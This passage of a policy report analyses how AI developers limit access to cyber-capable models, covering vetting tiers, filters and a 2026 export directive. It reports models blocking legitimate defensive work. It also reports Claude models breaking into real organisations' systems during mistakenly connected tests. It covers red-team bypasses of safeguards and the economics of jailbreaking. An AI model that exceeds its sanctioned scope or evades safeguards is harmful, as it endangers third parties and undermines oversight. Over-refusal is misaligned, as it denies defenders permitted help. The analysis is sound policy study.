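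Of the four risks, published fixes seem the most likely to help large numbers of less-skilled attackers. These attackers don't need the restricted model, because they can use a public or downloadable one to write an exploit for a flaw the restricted model found. There is little sign of this so far, since by November attackers had exploited hardly any of the catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

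This risk does not come mainly from restricting the model. A search by Anthropic's staff alone would also have led to a wave of fixes, and software makers already publish many fixes for flaws that people found without AI. Partners add to the number of fixes, but they can also fix flaws that Anthropic's staff would never have seen.

### What the announcement gave away

Other developers learned from Anthropic's announcement that a model could find and exploit serious flaws largely by itself. Carlini and colleagues said they hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have these skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival could conclude that improving its own general model would be enough to produce the same skills.

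It is hard to say how much this sped anyone up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks, so it must have done most of the work before the announcement. The Chinese developers who caught up later had more time to respond, but they already had strong commercial reasons to improve their models' coding.

The announcement included much less detail about the flaws themselves, because software makers had fixed almost none of them yet. For some flaws, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic fingerprint, a string of characters that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Anthropic can later publish the document, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. This lets the company prove that it already had a finding without giving attackers the details.

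Publicity can also make people want access to a restricted model. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, a security company, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge". The forum group's success on launch day and a Russian-speaking attacker's repeated attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model both fit this explanation, though the attacker may have wanted better tools whether or not Anthropic advertised them.

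Anthropic probably couldn't have avoided this publicity by running Glasswing in secret. The model's name had leaked before the launch, and dozens of organisations would have had to keep quiet about it. Secrecy would also have left defenders outside the programme without a warning. Tech Brew (2026) points out that the forum group had the model before CISA did, the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. Agencies like CISA at least learned from the announcement what to prepare for.

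The announcement motivates novices but gives them no new ability. It is more useful to capable groups that can build a similar model or try to steal one.

### Misuse by partners and their staff

There is no well-documented public case of a partner's employee using a Mythos model for a real attack, but such misuse could be hard to spot. Partners are supposed to look for flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them, so a request from a dishonest employee may look just like one from an honest colleague. Whether it is misuse depends on whose software the request concerns and what the employee does with the answer.

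People who deceive their employers can go unnoticed for months. Mandiant's investigations include many cases of North Koreans who took IT jobs at foreign companies, usually under false identities. According to Kutscher, intruders in these cases and in spying cases typically went undetected for 122 days, compared with 14 days across all investigations. An insider who joined a Glasswing partner at the launch and went undetected for 122 days would have had the model until August, for most of the time before a downloadable model could write exploits about as well.

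Anthropic has asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow stricter rules. By default, they should run cyber tests in a sealed environment without internet access, state the permitted targets in every prompt, and monitor the model continuously. At the end of August, almost five months after the launch, Anthropic was still writing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5.

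A series of accidents shows how long harmful activity can go unnoticed when nobody is watching closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular and one of the models as Mythos 5. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

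Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no others as serious. Nobody had deliberately misused a model, and the same accidents could have happened if Anthropic had shared its models only with testers. But the company had the evidence for months before it looked, so keeping records of what partners do isn't enough to stop misuse quickly. Anthropic has since built a system that checks its own high-risk tests in real time and can block an action before the model carries it out.

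An insider is likely to be skilled already, since partners mostly give the model to security staff and programmers. The model would save such a person time and let them attack harder targets. Less-skilled attackers could benefit if the insider sold or leaked the results, and cancelling the insider's account wouldn't recover what they had already copied.

| What gets out | Can the developer take it back? | Who could use it |
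|---|---|---|
| A login | Yes, once it notices | Almost anyone, but only a few people at a time |
| The weights | No | Mainly groups with powerful computers |
| A list of unfixed flaws | No, though fixes gradually make it useless | Experts, or people with a model that can write exploits |
| A finished exploit | No, though a fix eventually stops it from working | Anyone who can run ready-made tools |

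Criminals already sell ready-made tools to novices, so a single dishonest expert with a finished exploit could help many people who have no access to the model. Keeping the model in-house would reduce this risk but not remove it, because Anthropic's staff also hold details of thousands of unfixed vulnerabilities. Partners can limit the damage by letting each employee search only the software they work on and see only the findings they need. An insider could still betray their employer, but would have much less to sell to people attacking other organizations.

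## How many defenders should have access?

Giving more organisations access to a model lets defenders search more software for flaws, but it also adds people who might leak or misuse the model. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations. A week later OpenAI said it was opening its own security programme to thousands of individuals. Some security researchers want developers to go further by letting any customer use the strongest models and monitoring for misuse.

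| | Small chosen group | Verified access at scale | General availability with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Project Glasswing in its first months | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Saxe's proposal |
| Who gets in | Organisations whose software many people depend on | People and organisations that apply and pass a check | Any customer |
| How the developer checks them | One by one, including their own security | Identity checks, secure logins and a promise to do only authorised work | By watching what they do |
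| What they may do | Advanced security work, with few blocks | More at each higher tier | Most security work, until the developer detects misuse |
| What can go wrong | The developer overlooks organisations that need help | A dishonest applicant passes or an honest one fails | An attacker does damage before anyone notices |

### Choosing the most important organisations

Anthropic chose its partners largely by how much harm an attack on them could do. Many of those it added in June were software vendors, and a vendor's fix can protect all its customers. A few hundred well-chosen partners could therefore cover much of the software that everyone else uses. A small group also lets the developer look closely at each partner. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

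But this approach can miss small organisations that are important collectively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 water utilities each serve 20,000 people, or 100 million in total. For most of its new partners, Anthropic estimated that an attack on that partner alone could affect that many people. If the utilities all use the same control software, giving its maker access would help protect them all from flaws in that software, but it wouldn't fix a reused password or a login page that a utility has left open to the internet.

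Anthropic always thought more than a few hundred members would be needed. It wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and in October it too moved to verified access. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the new programme, says individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, which members need for simulated attacks. The third tier is Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks, and every member has to let Anthropic keep records of their use.

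### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI began its programme in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find flaws in "my code" could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking. Individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government identity document, and Willison (2026) says a company called Persona processes these photos. Businesses could apply for access for a whole team.

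OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls the principle behind the programme "democratized access". The company wanted to use objective criteria, automate the checks over time and avoid having to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

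The first participants that OpenAI named were mostly large banks and technology companies, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). At least two of them, JPMorgan Chase and Cloudflare, were also in Project Glasswing. OpenAI has also started each of its specialised security models with a fairly small group:

| Month in 2026 | Model | First users |
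|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved members of the programme's higher tier |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | A few members of the higher tier |

The early Cyber models differed from OpenAI's ordinary ones mainly in which requests they would carry out. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company didn't intend the May preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also trained the later Cyber models to be better at some tasks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber to the rest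 of the higher tier within weeks.

Since August the programme has had two tiers, under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the filters that screen ordinary customers' requests. Daybreak Red adds the Cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often the models carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

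| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customer | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, joining Daybreak Blue made almost no difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused them even with the filters off. OpenAI can therefore admit many people to Blue without giving each of them an attack tool, unless they find prompts that get past the model's refusals. The number of people in Red matters much more for safety. By September the two tiers together had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but OpenAI didn't say how many were in each tier.

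Shao also reports that Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards. So by December all three companies were using some form of verified access, and the main practical question was how many people to trust with the most permissive versions.

### What an identity check can't tell

OpenAI wrote in May that it could widen access as it became more confident about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. Checking an identity document shows only who the user is. A penetration tester and a thief may both give their real names, and a company's permission for a test is usually a private contract that the model's developer never sees.

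A developer that checks many people will also make many mistakes. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are dishonest. If the check stops 90% of the dishonest applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones, 10 dishonest people get in and 495 honest people don't. A stricter check would admit fewer dishonest people but would probably reject more honest ones. A developer that admits only 50 organisations can spend days on each and avoid most of these errors, but it turns away nearly everyone.

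Identity checks are still useful because they make misuse riskier. Someone who has shown their passport can't simply open a new account after a ban, and the police would have a name to investigate. But a criminal can steal an approved person's login, so OpenAI has required individual members of Daybreak to use hardware security keys since September.

Developers also need records of what members do. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might not be available to customers who don't let it keep their data. Keeping the data makes misuse easier to investigate, but requiring customers to allow this could exclude defenders whose contracts forbid sharing code, and the records could be valuable to a thief.

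### Would monitoring be enough?

Security researcher Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that developers should make strong cyber capabilities generally available in closed models, watch for abuse and respond quickly. The argument depends on three premises.

Defenders outnumber attackers, and Saxe points out that defenders also have far more computing power and can check software before they release it. But companies don't necessarily protect one another, and an attacker may need to get into only one. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in which extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

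A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share x of them, and defenders fix all those they find. The number left for attackers to use is

100 × x × (1 − x)

That number rises from 9 to 21 if a better model raises x from 10% to 30%, but falls from 21 to 9 if the model raises x from 70% to 90%. Giving everyone the same model could therefore make a thoroughly searched browser safer and a neglected billing system less safe.

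Saxe's point about computing power matters because one side may search harder than the other. If defenders find 90% of the flaws and attackers find 30%, attackers can use only 3%. Saxe thinks defenders will make this effort because they are already losing. Murphy and Stone are less optimistic because companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack.

**Less-skilled attackers use monitored services.** The attacker in the firewall campaign used commercial models from at least two companies, and Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year. Saxe says attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. This may be true of careful professionals, but it is a poor description of less-skilled attackers. Saxe also cites AI companies' threat reports as evidence that AI has mostly improved existing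 methods, but those reports exist partly because attackers use the companies' services.

Monitoring can still work if it catches attackers early enough. But the firewall campaign lasted more than five weeks, so an attacker may do a lot of harm before being caught. Relying on monitoring alone is riskier with a model that can write an exploit overnight than with one that needs a week of human guidance.

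Saxe has good evidence for the premise that restriction keeps the best tools from defenders. Many defenders were meeting frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI limited the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

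The most permissive model isn't always the best for defence. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing useful reports about them, perhaps because its reports were shorter. A company that wants to check its own code may therefore lose little by using the general model. Restriction is a bigger problem for people who have to prove that an attack works, such as penetration testers, but verified access can give them the tool without releasing it to everyone.

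Saxe's case has become stronger since July because open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview. Restricting a hosted model now does less to stop attackers but still inconveniences defenders.

### The organisations least able to use access

Murphy and Stone worry most about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In the British survey they cite, only 19% of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year. Leading-edge companies such as Google, by contrast, can afford to search for flaws in other people's software as well as their own.

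Neglecting security may have made financial sense for many trailing-edge organisations. Their managers assumed that attackers wouldn't bother with them, and customers bear much of the cost when someone steals their data. AI changes the attacker's calculation. An attack is worth trying for money if

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attack

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack on a small company would yield $5,000 and that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The expected payoff is $500. An attempt that takes $2,000 worth of an expert's time would lose money on average, but one that an agent can make for $50 would be profitable, even though the company's defences haven't changed.

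These organisations are also the most likely victims of less-skilled attackers, who do best against old flaws and missing protections. Yet they would seldom qualify for a small group chosen by importance. They could apply for verified access or buy a generally available model, but they would still need someone to run it, judge its findings and install the fixes. Those already behind on updates would gain little from a list of new flaws.

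Saxe lists many of the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, including exposed administration pages, missing two-factor authentication and out-of-date software. An organisation can fix all of these without a restricted model. For organisations that lag behind in security, staff time is probably a bigger constraint than access to such a model.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. The credit pays for the model but not for an employee to act on what it finds. The announcement sets no target for how many flaws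 recipients should fix.

Two smaller parts of the plan seem better suited to the problem. OpenAI is working with an American organisation that supports thousands of public bodies, including hospitals and schools, to train an initial group of defenders and help them with fixes. It also supplies its models to security companies, which offer more than 35 products and services based on them. A small utility may benefit more from a security company that uses the model on its behalf than from using the model itself.

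### Defenders in other countries

In June, foreign defenders found that their access could depend on the American government as well as on the developer. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after launching them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of defenders, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

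OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, but said this shouldn't become the normal process. Alex Stamos, the security expert who had predicted how soon open-weight models would catch up, criticised the action against Fable 5. He had reviewed an analysis of the model and found that it posed no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones (Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)).

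Countries outside the first group still benefit when someone fixes widely used software. A fix to Linux helps a hospital in Kenya as much as one in Ohio, if both install it. But an American partner has little reason to search the software behind another country's tax system or local banks for flaws, so someone in that country has to do it.

Anthropic didn't name the organisations it added in its June expansion. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported only that a few unnamed Indian organisations had joined. Keeping the names secret makes it harder for criminals to target members for their logins, but also makes it hard to see which countries and industries the programme has missed.

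Allied governments have since gained more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. Defenders elsewhere may instead choose Chinese open-weight models, which they can download without permission. Saxe considers this a serious security risk in itself, because organisations could come to depend on models under China's indirect control to run their computers.

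### How the best number changes

A developer can decide whether to admit one more organisation by comparing two amounts:

harm its work would prevent, and chance of a leak or misuse × harm that would follow

The example below uses invented yearly figures.

| Organisation | Harm its work prevents | Chance of a leak or misuse | Expected harm if an incident costs $100 million | Expected harm if an incident costs $5 million |
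|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major software maker | $20 million | 1% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Mid-sized security company | $500,000 | 0.5% | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Small town's IT office | $30,000 | 0.5% | $500,000 | $25,000 |

If an incident costs $100 million, the developer should admit the software maker and turn away the town, while the security company is a borderline case. If an incident costs $5 million, the developer should admit all three. The software maker is the most likely to have an incident because it has the most staff, but it is still the best choice because so many people use its products.

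An incident does less harm when the member has only a lower tier of access, or when attackers can already download a similar model. The best number of members therefore depends on both conditions. A developer might start a new model with a few dozen organisations, then admit thousands as rivals catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests in the autumn, and since then there has been much less reason to keep defenders away from Mythos 5. It may still make sense to give fewer organisations access to GPT-6 Cyber.

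How much harm a new member prevents also depends on who already has access. A tenth bank that searches Linux will find many of the same flaws as the other nine, and the maintainers may already have more reports than they can handle. A regional hospital group that searches its own software and has the staff to fix it may prevent more harm than another large company would, even though far fewer people depend on the hospital group.

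## What has to be in place before general release?

Most people who write or run software will never apply for access, however many defenders a developer vets. To let all of them use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the developer needs safeguards that stop attackers without hindering everyone else. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that such safeguards would have to be "both strong and precise enough", and that no developer that it knew of had built them yet.

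A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now good enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had been working on the problem since at least April, and it doubled the staff assigned to it in the month before the launch. It also accepted safeguards that, as it admitted at the launch, were stricter than it would like and would sometimes block harmless requests.

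### Why precision is hard

A developer could stop most misuse by refusing to discuss security at all, but then defenders couldn't use the model either. In July Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's safeguards use:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the safeguards to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit this work to people it trusts |
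| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, investigating a break-in | Allow |

The second category causes the most trouble, because the text of a request for an exploit rarely shows whether the user has the target's permission.

Harmful requests are also rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks come from honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million security requests a week, of which 1,000 are harmful.

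| Invented filter | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: blocks 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones | 100 | 9,990 |
| Strict: blocks 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones | 10 | 49,950 |

The strict filter lets through a tenth as many harmful requests, but about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose as a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

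### What Fable 5's safeguards do

Anthropic combines several safeguards so that if an attacker gets past one, another may still stop the attack. Besides the usual refusals and account monitoring, Fable 5 has separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When they flag a security request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic also keeps customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days so it can investigate attacks spread over many requests.

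A blocked novice therefore still gets help from Opus 4.8, which is newer than the public models that solved all of RAND's challenges. The safeguards withhold only the extra help that Fable 5 could provide.

Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is a poor measure of how often they interrupt defenders, because most customers aren't doing security work. If 2% of sessions involved security, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them and the average could still be below 5%. Security workers joked on launch day about how often Fable 5 refused basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

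There was better evidence that the safeguards were strong. They stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of attack skills, although nobody tried to evade them in those tests. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a bypass, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should block. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of behaviours rather than just one. However, AISI made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief test, and a determined attacker would have much longer.

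### The June directive

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department issued the directive that took Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, offline. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

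Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive had raised it with senior officials. Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but it was unclear what evidence supported this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

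The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials had given the company no details and only 90 minutes to take the model down, and that it had never refused to fix anything.

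### How serious was the weakness?

Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic disputed this on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

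Two weeks later, Anthropic published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic gave eight other models the same exploit task, and all of them succeeded, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

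Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on international export controls, read the research and called the restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided". More than 100 security leaders and experts eventually signed an open letter against the order, according to SC Media. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders and that no real risk justified it.

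Moussouris got the research from Anthropic, so this review wasn't fully independent. But the government's case is harder to check, because officials made it mainly through anonymous briefings and social media posts. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this bypass, but that doesn't rule out that someone could have found a worse one.

The open letter's signatories went further than Anthropic had. They wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic had described Mythos 5 at launch as the world's strongest cybersecurity model. If the signatories were right, there was also little reason to keep Mythos 5 from the public. The test results suggest they were partly right. Mythos Preview was far better than older public models at writing exploits, but GPT-5.5 had matched the April version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated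 network.

### How access returned

The Commerce Department's exemption of 26 June let some American defenders, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

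Anthropic trained a new detection system that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic doesn't describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

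The result was a less precise filter. If the bypass was as harmless as Anthropic said, defenders got more refusals and very little extra safety. The government may have gained more from the promise of early testing, since testing could reveal a serious bypass before a launch instead of three days after it.

### The arrangement in December 2026

Anthropic still sells one version of its strongest model to the public and gives another to vetted users. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For most of Fable 5.2's applications, flagged security requests still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. People whose legitimate work is blocked can apply for wider permissions, on terms set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

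| Access | Who can get it | Security work it allows | Target for a decision | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | Everyday secure coding and fixes | No application | No limit |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks and exploit writing, with permission | Two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
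| Specialized Access | Organisations | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | None | 25 |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher who passes an identity check can now use a Mythos model, though with more blocks than a professional attack-testing team. In April, only about 50 organisations could use one. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier. Anthropic bans extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier.

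Companies and government bodies that want Red Team Access for their own testers have to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Outside testing firms supply evidence such as an accreditation or a client reference. These checks help distinguish testers from criminals, which a model can't do on its own. But they don't show whether a particular request is authorised, and a dishonest employee could still attack a system that nobody had approved for testing.

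Monitoring also has a gap. Anthropic keeps records for 30 days by default, but some customers who were already exempt remain exempt for now. Anthropic is preparing a system that would check these customers' requests automatically while the records stay on the customers' own systems.

Safeguards now matter for Anthropic's ordinary products as well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could get, scored 61.7%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. So the public can already buy a model that would outperform a recent restricted one on this test if its safeguards failed.

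### What standard should a release meet?

One possible standard is that nobody should be able to get past the safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can meet this standard today, and argues that requiring it would stop nearly all new releases. Testing also couldn't prove that a model met the standard. If 1,000 independent test attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.95).

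A more realistic standard is that the release should add no more risk than models already available to the public. Anthropic says its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable" to those of existing models. It designed the safeguards to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.

The administration seems to have compared what the models could do if their safeguards failed, while Anthropic compared what users could get with the safeguards working. An official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they weren't as capable as Mythos, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government first. Which comparison is more useful depends on how likely someone is to find a serious bypass. Fable 5 adds little risk if a universal bypass is very unlikely, but the model's full ability matters more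 if one is likely to appear within months.

A standard based on existing models can also weaken over time. If each release can add 5% to the risk and still count as "comparable", 14 releases nearly double it (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98), even though no single release looks reckless. A careless developer could also lower the standard for everyone else, since a model released without good safeguards becomes part of the baseline for the next one. A regulator could avoid the first problem by comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date. The second is harder to solve, because withholding a capability that attackers can already download mainly hurts defenders.

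The third option is to require safeguards that make misuse take more resources than less-skilled attackers have. Anthropic has a similar goal. It expects someone to find a universal bypass eventually, but wants finding one to take enough time and resources that the company can respond before anyone uses it widely.

### Why imperfect safeguards may stop novices

The average cost of getting past the safeguards is

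cost of each attempt ÷ chance that an attempt works

The cost includes the attacker's time and any accounts they lose to bans. An attacker motivated by money should keep trying only if the model's extra value to them, over the best model they can use freely, exceeds that cost. The figures below are invented.

| Invented attacker | Cost per attempt | Chance it works | Average cost of getting through | Extra value of the model | Worth trying? |
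|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | $20 | 0.1% | $20,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Expert | $200 | 2% | $10,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Novice using an expert's bypass | $20 | 50% | $40 | $2,000 | Yes |

The safeguards stop novices at first but not experts, who are better at finding bypasses and have more to gain from them. Once an expert shares or sells a bypass, novices can use it too. The safeguards therefore keep stopping novices only if bypasses stay secret or the developer blocks them quickly.

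Narrow bypasses enable less harm than universal ones because a complex attack requires several kinds of help. Suppose an attack requires five tasks that the safeguards block, and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding a narrow bypass for each. If the chances are independent, the attacker would get help with all five tasks only about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024). An attacker with a 30% chance of finding a universal bypass would get help with all five 30% of the time.

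Responding quickly to bypasses matters because a model like Mythos Preview can write an exploit overnight. Anthropic took up to 18 days after the directive to deploy its fix for Amazon's bypass. The delay exposed nobody because Fable 5 was offline throughout. Anthropic has since promised to start responding to the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms them, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

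Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 to decide which bypasses are most urgent. The score depends on how far a bypass takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find out about it. A bypass that leads to the same discovery can therefore score differently over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find it before then would have been dangerous, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

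The scale may underrate bypasses that help only novices. Anthropic gives the top score for added capability to bypasses that provide expert-level results or greatly speed up experts. But a bypass that lets thousands of people do what only trained testers could do before might cause more harm than one that saves a few experts some time. The scores for how easy the bypass is to use and to find partly correct for this. Also scoring the number of people who could newly carry out an attack would correct for it more directly.

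If attackers could download an equally good model, the extra value to the novice in the table above would fall from $2,000 to almost nothing, and the novice would have no reason to look for a bypass.

### Who should decide?

Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes their access programmes as a new centre of power in the security industry. A developer knows its model best, but it also profits from releasing the model and may compete with some of the companies that apply for access.

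The June directive showed that the government could overrule a developer within hours, but its legal authority to do so was uncertain. The Commerce Department had previously advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, isn't an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

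The order was also poorly targeted. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, but vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 as well, even though their version ran without the cyber safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A hospital or power company that depends on a model for its defence needs to know that it won't lose access overnight.

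Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, also called for Congress to create a legal framework for testing and approving models. Such a law could specify who decides, what evidence they need, how long they have and how a developer can appeal. It would also apply to every developer, which matters because Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its models, and Warner questioned whether national security was the real reason for the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

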